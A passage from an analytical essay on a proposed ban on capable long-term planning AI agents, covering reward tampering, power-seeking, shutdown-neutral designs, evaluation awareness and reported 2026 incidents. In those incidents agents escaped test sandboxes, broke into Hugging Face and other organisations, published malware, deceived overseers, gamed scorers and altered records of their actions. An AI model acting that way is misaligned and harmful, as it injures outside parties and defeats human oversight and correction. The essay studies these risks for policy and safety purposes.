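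Cohen's first reply makes the argument without the word "reward". An agent that has to learn its task as it works must treat some observation as evidence of what the task is. In a video game this is the score, and for a chatbot it might be a user saying "perfect, that's great". The observation reaches the agent through a microphone or a wire, so the agent could interfere with it. His second reply is that Turner is describing a system with a very strong bias towards the intended goal. A system whose only goal is to win at chess behaves exactly like one that is certain that reward comes only from winning at chess. The disagreement is then about whether training gives generally capable systems such a bias. Cohen doubts it because he finds it hard to believe that a system could be far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to.

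The host offered human evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim, and many use contraception. Cohen answered that evolution is slow, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, and that it acts only on lives people have actually lived. A training algorithm with a good model of the world can simulate situations that have not yet occurred, identify policies that would earn little reward in them, and correct those policies in advance.

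These replies work best for an agent that continues to receive feedback while it works. They are less convincing for a system that its developer trains, freezes and deploys without further reward. In one standard example, an agent learns a game in which the star it must reach is always on the right, and afterwards it goes right even when the star is on the left. Cohen expects agents that cannot correct such errors to be of limited use. But a language model can learn what a new task requires by reading the instructions, so it may be very useful without treating any later signal as its reward. The billing agent from earlier might treat the firm's tests as evidence of whether the records have moved correctly, or it might treat passing the tests as the goal, which would give it a reason to rewrite them. Turner's objection makes the conclusion less likely for systems trained as they are today,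 but does not rule it out.

### Whether the agent could win

The host pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it would be very hard. He assumes only that some way exists if the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would find it. Superior intelligence would not help an agent that started from a hopeless position, so the assumption that advanced agents beat weaker opponents adds little unless victory is possible.

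The argument applies less clearly to weaker agents. Cohen doubted that a moderately advanced agent would cause a moderate catastrophe in the same way, because people would switch it off as soon as it did anything alarming. Until it could escape human control, it would earn the most reward over the long term by behaving well. Good behavior in tests might therefore not show what an agent would do once it could escape.

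Developers might hope to guard a powerful agent with other agents. If the guards are reinforcement learners too, Cohen expects them to be unreliable for the same reasons. The most powerful agent could offer to take control and give every guard maximal reward forever if the guards did nothing to stop it. A developer could instead reward one agent for frustrating another. Cohen compared this arrangement to two people throwing basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides and relying on the balls to collide above it every time. His objection to guards depends on the earlier assumptions, since a guard that does not care about controlling its reward, such as an imitation learner, would have no reason to accept the offer.

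### From reinforcement learners to planners in general

The proposed ban also covers planners that are not reinforcement learners, and part of the argument applies directly to them. An inverse reinforcement learner watches people, infers what they are trying to achieve, and pursues that goal without receiving a reward. Cohen argues that it faces a similar ambiguity. The people it watches may be acting to improve their lives, but their actions also reliably cause the machine to record human-like behaviour. An agent that took the recording to be the people's goal would seize the machine and keep entering such behaviour into it. Cohen concedes that an agent might dismiss this theory more readily than a reinforcement learner would dismiss the proximal model.

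A planner whose programmers wrote its goal directly into its code may receive no evidence about the goal that it could tamper with. The argument that it would escape human control then has to rely on the short version, with "goal" in place of "reward". Shutdown would prevent the agent from achieving almost any goal. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* quotes Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalizes this idea in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation and resources.

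Turner, despite his doubts about reward, helped to prove theorems that support part of the thesis. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that a state that leads only to itself closes off every other option. Many models represent shutdown as such a state. Suppose an agent could end up permanently in any one of a hundred states, including shutdown, and that the rewards are assigned at random. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will prefer shutdown only if shutdown has the highest reward, which is true for one assignment in a hundred. Otherwise, it will avoid shutdown if it can. The same paper notes that catastrophe would also require the agent to regard the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. Developers also do not choose rewards at random, so the proportion of possible rewards that favour avoiding shutdown is not the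 probability that a real agent will resist it.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and the second is that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. For example, more money would help most people with most of their projects, but many of them do not devote their lives to getting it.

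In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test whether rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose the means on Bostrom's list. Of those means, he finds a bias only towards preserving one's desires. He also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards choices that offer more choices later, but concludes that the results at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

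An agent that seeks power may still stop well short of causing human extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare it to a state, which can want power without wanting to destroy every rival, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The agent in Cohen's thought experiment gives no weight to anyone's welfare, so it would take the last of the energy for even a tiny gain in security. A planner with several goals might find that it had to give up too much of something else to get that last bit of security.

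Two other criticisms concern the logic of convergence. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that has abandoned a goal is not failing to take the means to anything it still wants. This removes one supposed reason for an agent to resist attempts to change its goals, but gives it no reason to allow them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts probably do not support dangerous convergence.

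Most of these objections do little to weaken the original argument about reinforcement learners. That argument considers a single objective, expected reward, rather than many possible goals, so an action "promotes" the objective if it increases the expected total reward. The objections do weaken the argument's extension to other planners, some of which, as Cohen accepts, could be benign.

### Agents that do not mind when they stop

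Thornley has proposed a kind of planner that might be safe to switch off. He first shows why ordinary planners have a reason to interfere with the off switch. Suppose an agent makes money for its user, and prefers a long run that earns $2 to an equally long run that earns $1. If the agent is indifferent between a run that ends early and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the early end, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. If it is indifferent between the early end and the $2 run, it must prefer the early end to the $1 run, so it sometimes has a reason to cause shutdown. Adding runs that earn $3 and $4 does not help, because the agent can be indifferent between the early end and at most one of the long runs.

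This proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that whenever the agent has no preference between two options, any improvement to one will make it prefer that one. People do not always choose like this. Somebody who cannot decide between careers as an accountant and as a clown may still be undecided after the circus raises its offer by a dollar. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving artificial agents much more incomplete preferences. "POST" stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent. The agent would choose at random between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they were.

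Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down. Suppose it could spend $10 of the user's money to disable the off switch, with no other effect. For every length of life it considers, disabling the switch would only lose $10, so it keeps the money. The result does not depend on giving the agent the right goal, and an agent that wanted only to make paperclips would also leave the switch alone.

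The training method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning only in that it lowers the reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. As a simplified example, suppose an agent completes ten runs, each of which can be short or long, and every repeat of a length multiplies the reward for that length by 0.9. An agent that always chooses long runs earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.5. One that chooses each length five times earns about 8.2. The agent cannot see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it cannot deliberately alternate between them. The best it can do is choose at random, which earns about 8.0 on average.

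Thornley reports that the method worked well when he and his co-authors tested it on simple agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who used a reward of this type to train deep reinforcement learners in gridworlds, which are small simulated maps made of squares. They measured neutrality as

*−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)*,

where *P(l)* is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1 bit, one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the longer run scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness. This is good evidence that the training method can produce the intended behaviour, but a gridworld agent cannot talk anyone out of pressing a button, and the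 experiments do not show whether neutrality would survive in an agent that could.

Some philosophers might expect a capable agent to abandon incomplete preferences, because a clever trader can lead an agent with such preferences through a series of exchanges until it pays for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it. An engineer has little reason to care whether this behavior counts as rational, as long as training can produce it.

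A more practical worry is that an agent that is neutral about shutdown could still do harm. It might take over a data centre because the extra computers would help it however long it ran, and become harder to switch off as a side effect. It might also tamper with its reward and do a great deal of damage before anyone shut it down. Thornley himself presents neutrality as a third line of defence, after training agents to do what people want and to be averse to resisting shutdown. A neutral agent would still be an LTPA, since it ranks plans of equal length by how well they serve its goal. If it were capable enough, a ban on dangerously capable LTPAs would forbid it along with agents that resist shutdown.

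### If escape is possible but not likely

The Conversation article says that the argument may seem to need many assumptions, but that each is plausible when considered individually. But even if each assumption is plausible, they may be unlikely to all be true. If each of the six has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is about 53%. At 70% each, it is about 12%, and at 50% it is less than 2%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so a reader can accept most of Cohen's reasoning without accepting that the outcome is "likely".

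A much lower estimate could still justify a ban. On almost any view, a 2% chance that a system would cause human extinction is enough to justify forbidding it. If twenty firms each built such a system and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 33%. However, the mere possibility of disaster is not enough to justify a ban, since people can imagine how almost any technology might lead to catastrophe. Supporters of a ban need a reason to think that this class of systems in particular poses a substantial risk. The assumptions about hypotheses, bias and horizons provide one for reinforcement learners, but the reason is weaker for other planners.

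A lower estimate also makes false positives matter more. A legislature loses little by refusing all exceptions if most capable planners would escape, but if only a few would, it may be forbidding many useful systems to stop those few. It then has more reason to exempt designs that demonstrably break one of the assumptions. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that looking for such designs was the most promising way to find new ideas in AI safety. To get an exemption, a developer would have to explain which assumption fails and why it would still fail as the system became more capable. Thornley's agents might eventually qualify, but results from gridworlds would not be enough.

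Given this uncertainty, Cohen proposes restricting first and relaxing the rules as the science improves, because he thinks there is no time to wait for a precise boundary. The reasoning depends on the difference between a ban, which a legislature can repeal if it proves unnecessary, and an escape, which may be irreversible. Delay also has drawbacks, including the loss of whatever good the forbidden systems would have done in the meantime, so this difference supports a ban with regular reviews better than a permanent one.

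The likelihood of escape would also affect which governments obey a ban. If escape is likely, a government has a selfish reason not to build such an agent, and Cohen and Hutter warn armed forces that they could not direct one as a weapon. If escape is merely possible, a government might accept the risk to gain an advantage over a rival, and a ban would need more enforcement. A legislature that doubts present systems could defeat human opposition could still adopt the rule, but set the capability threshold higher, at the level where it begins to find such a defeat credible.

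## Why safety testing may fail to license such a system

Cohen and colleagues oppose using safety tests to license dangerously capable long-term planning agents because they think testing is unlikely to uncover the dangerous tendencies. Under such a scheme, a government would license agents one at a time, as it does new aircraft, instead of banning them all. A developer would build the agent, an inspector would test whether it tries to escape human control, and the agent would go into service if it passed.

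They reason that if the inspector gives the agent a real opportunity to escape, a dangerous agent may take it and succeed. If the inspector fakes the opportunity, perhaps with a simulated company on a simulated internet, an agent that sees through the simulation can behave well until somebody deploys it. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Kraus asked whether a sneaky enough test might get around this. Cohen thought that tricks would work until an agent recognised the test. By then, hundreds of papers might have shown the trick working on the most advanced agents of the day, but those results would not apply to agents that could recognise it. Osogami, in *Position* (2025), notes that people also behave differently in job interviews.

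The claim that an inspector learns nothing from a faked opportunity depends on three unstated assumptions: the agent can tell tests from real use, it has a reason to behave well in tests, and the inspector has no evidence except the agent's behaviour.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a new agent is dangerous. A safe agent always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes with probability *a*, because it sometimes sees through the test. After a pass, the chance that the agent is dangerous is

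*0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9)*.

If dangerous agents recognize the test and pass it half the time, a pass lowers the chance that an agent is dangerous from 10% to about 5%. If they do so 99% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.9%. Ten passes would lower it to about 0.01% in the first case, but only if the tests are independent. If every simulation has the same flaw, an agent that notices it would pass all ten tests as easily as one.

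Failing a test is much more informative than passing one. On these assumptions only a dangerous agent can fail, so a single failure shows that an agent is dangerous, however good such agents are at recognising tests. The dilemma is therefore a much weaker argument against using tests to detect dangerous agents than against using them to certify agents as safe.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes an experiment on its effects, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems. The researchers measured "covert actions", such as lying, withholding information, deliberately breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and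 o4-mini, to reason about a written set of rules against such conduct before acting, then tested them in 26 set-ups covering more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The models often wrote in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, that they might be in a test. The training made such remarks more explicit. When the researchers edited the chain of thought, covert actions became more frequent if they removed signs of this awareness and less frequent if they added some. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore occur only in tests.

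Anthropic's researchers got a similar result by a different method. Quartz reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, told an automated auditor that it thought it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, it recognised fewer tests and in some cases misbehaved more.

These results show that suspicion of a test changes behaviour, but the dilemma also requires a model that can tell tests from real use. A model that suspected a test everywhere would behave as well in real use as in the laboratory, so it would not pass the test and then misbehave. Researchers have begun to measure how hard it is to tell the two apart. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", a metric of how distinguishable audit transcripts are from those of real deployment. If nothing in a test distinguished it from real use,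 even a very capable agent would have to guess. But a more capable agent might detect a difference that an inspector cannot find.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so it ran this one without some of the safeguards it applies for customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that the company's models had never solved. Each task was to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software, and many were impossible.

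OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way to get online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

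The agents wanted to pass the test. Most had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating, but they reasoned that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were worried about, so the attack gained them nothing. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising in their chains of thought that it was outside their assignment. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part, though a few refused.

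OpenAI's staff had noticed some warning signs. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. When the agents' activity brought down a shared service on 4 July, engineers rebuilt it and the tests resumed, because those in charge did not know about the messages or grasp their significance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later, after another alarm.

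### Real systems taken for simulations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models entered outside organisations' systems in three incidents across 141,006 test runs. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour.

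The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

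Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew this reading and admitted that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time without the task history, were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning favoured whatever interpretation let it continue.

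Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience in a test where it deliberately allowed internet access. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in 122 runs with seven models, the institute counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, the agent invented online identities to press a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute found out because its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

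Cohen's dilemma concerns an agent that mistakes a test for reality, which gives the inspector useful information. Claude made, or claimed to make, the opposite mistake: these models treated reality as a test and broke into real organisations. Present models evidently do not distinguish the two reliably. That is little reassurance, because the break-ins still happened and a more capable agent might not make the same mistake.

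### Dangerous tests, detected misconduct

The incidents are good evidence that tests can be dangerous. None of the agents permanently escaped human control, and OpenAI was able to quarantine the main model involved. But OpenAI and Anthropic were running routine tests of hacking ability, not deliberately giving an agent a real chance to escape, and outsiders were still harmed.

The better an agent is at finding flaws in its test environment, the less an inspector can rely on having found them all first. OpenAI had tested and validated its sealed environment, but the agents got through by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the OpenAI and Anthropic cases involved different failures but shared a lack of monitoring, which suggests that the remedy is better engineering. That seems right for the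 Anthropic cases, which the company believes would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, but it is less convincing for the OpenAI case.

The claim that tests reveal nothing has less support. The agents misbehaved extensively, often while reasoning explicitly about the test, and left a long record of it. To see why they did not hold back, suppose misconduct in a test gives an agent a benefit *g*, inspectors detect it with probability *q*, and a detected agent loses future opportunities worth *V*. The agent benefits from holding back only if *qV* is greater than *g*. If its objective ends with the task, *V* is zero, so it has no reason to behave well for the sake of being deployed.

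The agents of July 2026 seem to have been of roughly this kind. Some tampered with records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, their stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The proposed ban covers agents that plan over years, which would have much more to lose by failing a test. The incidents therefore refute the general claim that tests are uninformative, but not Cohen's narrower claim about very capable long-term planners.

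Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misconduct this serious. The company learned of it from exercises that had accidentally become real, which is the trade-off the dilemma predicts. Once the researchers knew what to look for, however, they could safely reproduce much of the behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

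Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that "going rogue" is the right description. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, takes the incidents more seriously because agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes that their operators had not authorised, even though the developers had strong financial reasons to prevent this. Mitchell's point limits what the incidents can show about agents with ordinary assignments. But the instructions in the OpenAI test allowed the agents to use only one specified flaw, and in some of the British runs the agent went out of bounds even though it could have completed the task as intended.

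### Evidence from inside the agent

An inspector who could read an agent's plans would depend less on observing its behaviour. The agent's chain of thought sometimes reveals those plans. OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they were not running on the July tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company has improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

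Written reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic found that one new type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated. In the experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the models used some words in private senses. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, but the meaning of "overshadow" changed from one passage to the next. Sometimes a model reached the right decision in its reasoning and then did something else. Even the record of an agent's actions may be false. METR found that agents had altered the apparent results of commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These alterations were small trials and easy to spot, but METR might have missed more sophisticated ones.

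Interpretability research examines the computations inside a model as well as its words. For Mythos 5, it gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, which is too weak a basis for a licensing decision. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is more promising because, if inspectors could reliably switch off a model's awareness of being tested, a test it would otherwise recognise could become informative again. Inspectors would still need to show that they had removed all of that awareness and had not changed the model in other ways.

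### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require one from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. A safety case for an AI agent would require the developer to show that the agent is safe instead of waiting for an inspector to find a fault.

The developer could argue either that the agent would not try to escape or that it could not escape even if it tried. The first claim would require evidence about the agent's motives that tests and interpretability do not yet provide. There is more evidence for claims of the second kind. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise the infrastructure in the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. Anthropic found that the filters on one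 of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it first disclosed.

Dangerously capable agents are those that might be able to defeat the safeguards around them. A safety case that relies on those safeguards can therefore support licensing weaker agents, but not the agents that the ban is meant to stop. Cohen told Kraus that the intelligence an agent needs to escape depends on the world it is in, and that people might make a world where escaping takes more intelligence. If defences improved, a regulator could raise the capability threshold for the ban without trusting the agents any more than before.

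### Evaluators inside the laboratory

A developer benefits from a favourable safety case, so someone else has to check it. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI for six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought. They questioned nine researchers and accepted no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. Their report supplied much of the public evidence about how the agents reasoned.

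The investigators' access had limits that would matter in a licensing decision. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreement did not cover how the misconduct arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of its judgement calls. The three investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

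METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, could take weeks or months. Evaluators with this much access can check a developer's claims far better than a regulator who reads the finished report. However, they face the same dilemma as the developer when they test the agent, and their independence does not help them tell whether it is pretending.

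### Testing below the danger line

Developers could also test in stages, checking each new agent while it is still too weak to escape and stopping if the results get worse. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and studied smaller ones first. Staged testing gives a warning if bad tendencies appear before agents can hide them or escape. So far the tendencies have appeared first, which counts in favour of the method.

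After a warning, a developer will train the next model to behave better, and must then decide whether any improvement is genuine. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They may have become more careful about real harm, or better at recognising simulations. The same uncertainty would remain if a later model's rate fell to zero. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

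### What would justify lifting a ban

A long record of good behaviour in ordinary tests would not be enough to license an agent, since one waiting for an opportunity to misbehave could have the same record. Testing the inspectors would give better evidence. One group of researchers could train hidden dangerous goals into some models that are too weak to escape, and a second group would try to identify those models. As a first step towards this, researchers in the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Later safety training suppressed the goal but did not fully erase it, and hostile prompts could still bring it back.

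If inspectors caught all 300 models with planted hidden goals, they could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 1% of similar models. An inspector who initially thought a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous could then lower that estimate to about 0.1% if the model passed. This estimate would apply only to hidden goals like the planted ones, in models about as capable as those in the trial. To extend it to stronger agents, researchers would also need a theory of why the method works and why it would keep working as capability increases.

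Cohen told Kraus that researchers do not "really have a roadmap" for making an agent that could thwart human control but would not. A legislature could still raise the threshold in small steps, each only slightly beyond the most capable agents on which inspectors had proved their methods. It could also require that outsiders choose the trials and have access to the model itself. After each step, the inspectors would repeat the trial on the newly permitted agents before the legislature raised the threshold again.

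## Setting the capability line with compute and lists of abilities

A legislature needs a way to decide where the capability threshold lies before it can raise it in small steps. Cohen and colleagues want regulators to decide this before anyone builds the agent, because testing a finished one may be unsafe. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen proposed that regulators list the abilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure, then estimate the resources and the kind of training that could produce them. Any LTPA built with that level of resources would count as dangerously capable, even if it turned out to lack the abilities.

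### What belongs on the list

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early test for abilities of this kind. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In preliminary tests, the model was ineffective at both and at avoiding shutdown. The testers had not fine-tuned it (given it extra training on relevant examples) for the task. According to the report, they would need to do so, and to test the final version, before reaching a reliable judgement.

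*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also discusses deception, persuasion, programming and cybersecurity, and AI research. It adds long-term planning, on the ground that any plan for taking control of humanity would probably be complex and slow. The ban covers only long-term planning agents, so the ban's list can concentrate on the other abilities such an agent would need.

Some definitions also include systems that are one step away from being dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a harmful system, or if somebody could modify it to do so. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, covered models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Such wording would help with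 the legal imitator that somebody retrains into an illegal planner, but it also covers many more systems.

For Cohen's purpose, the list can omit some abilities as long as it includes the one that takes the least compute to produce. Suppose an agent could escape by hacking if its developer used 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it, or by persuasion if the developer used 10²⁸. The line belongs at 10²⁷ FLOP. Leaving persuasion off the list would not move the line, but leaving off hacking would put it at 10²⁸, ten times too high.

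### Who bears the uncertainty

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous planner would take, so the compute limit depends on how regulators handle that uncertainty. Cohen would forbid anyone to run a planning algorithm with so much compute that "you can't rule out the possibility" of escape. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, because a regulator could block a proposed system by showing only that nobody can confidently say it isn't dangerous.

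Suppose regulators' best guess is that a system needs 10²⁸ FLOP to be dangerous, and their uncertainty about the exponent is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If they forbade only systems that were more likely than not to have enough compute to be dangerous, the line would be at 10²⁸. If they accepted no more than a 1% chance, the line would be about 2.3 standard deviations lower, at roughly 5 × 10²⁵. With a standard deviation of 2, the same 1% limit would put the line at about 2 × 10²³. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the rule stricter, which gives developers a reason to pay for research that reduces the uncertainty. The law would have to specify the acceptable chance, because nobody can rule out danger altogether.

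Cohen gave only a rough figure, telling Kraus that regulators might be confident about anything below "10 to the 20 something" FLOP, or "maybe 10 to the 30 something", depending on how the next few years went. Read literally, these phrases span nearly twenty orders of magnitude. He was illustrating a method and called compute a crude measure, but even a small change within that range would matter a great deal in practice. For example, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) reported in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that around 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded 10²⁶.

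According to Cohen, no system that year was existentially dangerous. If those 20 models had all counted as LTPAs, a ban at 10²⁵ would have produced 20 false positives, and a ban at 10²⁶ none. Cohen said there would "absolutely" be false positives under his proposal. He hoped to reduce them by allowing pure imitators and systems clearly below the line, and eventually by learning which agents would escape if given the opportunity.

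### Thresholds of risk, capability and compute

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three ways to draw such a line. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold specifies a model ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A compute threshold specifies an amount of training compute.

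Society cares about risk, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Capabilities are easier to assess, and compute is easier still, though each is a less direct guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds for decisions. Compute should only identify the models that need a closer look, not determine whether a risky project may go ahead.

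Developers' own safety frameworks mostly follow this pattern. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies based on capability thresholds. OpenAI was still testing for dangerous abilities in 2026. The hacking test that ended in the Hugging Face break-in was one of those it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. In Koessler and colleagues' account, a company whose model crosses a capability threshold may continue the project once it has adequate safeguards in place.

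Cohen's rule forbids any long-term planning agent built with enough compute, without further examination, which is a use of compute that Koessler and colleagues advise against. The disagreement comes from the testing dilemma. If inspectors can safely measure a finished agent's abilities, a crude filter is enough, because a better test will follow. If the agent might escape during the test or underperform on purpose, the decision has to rest on the filter alone. Cohen's rule therefore makes much more sense near the level where escape becomes possible than below it.

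Koessler and colleagues also criticise companies for mostly asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and seldom asking how likely that harm is. Ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, because society may have other defences. Cohen's standard is open to the same criticism, although it is deliberately strict.

### What compute can tell a regulator in advance

Compute has one advantage that no test of abilities can match, which is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. A common estimate for a language model is

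*C = 6ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Osogami applies it to Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. The result is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator could do this sum from two numbers in a project plan.

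Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out computers, can check the compute figure without seeing proprietary details. Using more compute also costs more, so a rule based on compute has little effect on small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that a government could require an audit before each of the largest training runs, because only a few companies can carry them out and each does so only once or twice a year.

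A capability line set with compute is useful only if compute predicts what a model will be able to do. For several years it did so fairly well, because language models shared the same basic architecture and differed mainly in size and data. Researchers described how a model's performance depends on its size, data and compute in what are called scaling laws.

Osogami sets out the assumption behind any compute limit. If long experience shows that every agent trained with up to 10²⁴ FLOP is very safe, a regulator might allow 10²⁵, assuming that a tenfold increase makes only a modest difference whatever else the developer changes. The assumption is reasonable while developers keep to the same design. It fails if a new technique produces the same abilities with much less training, or if the abilities come from computation after training.

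### How quickly a compute line goes out of date

Algorithms improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take

*10²⁶ / gᵗ*

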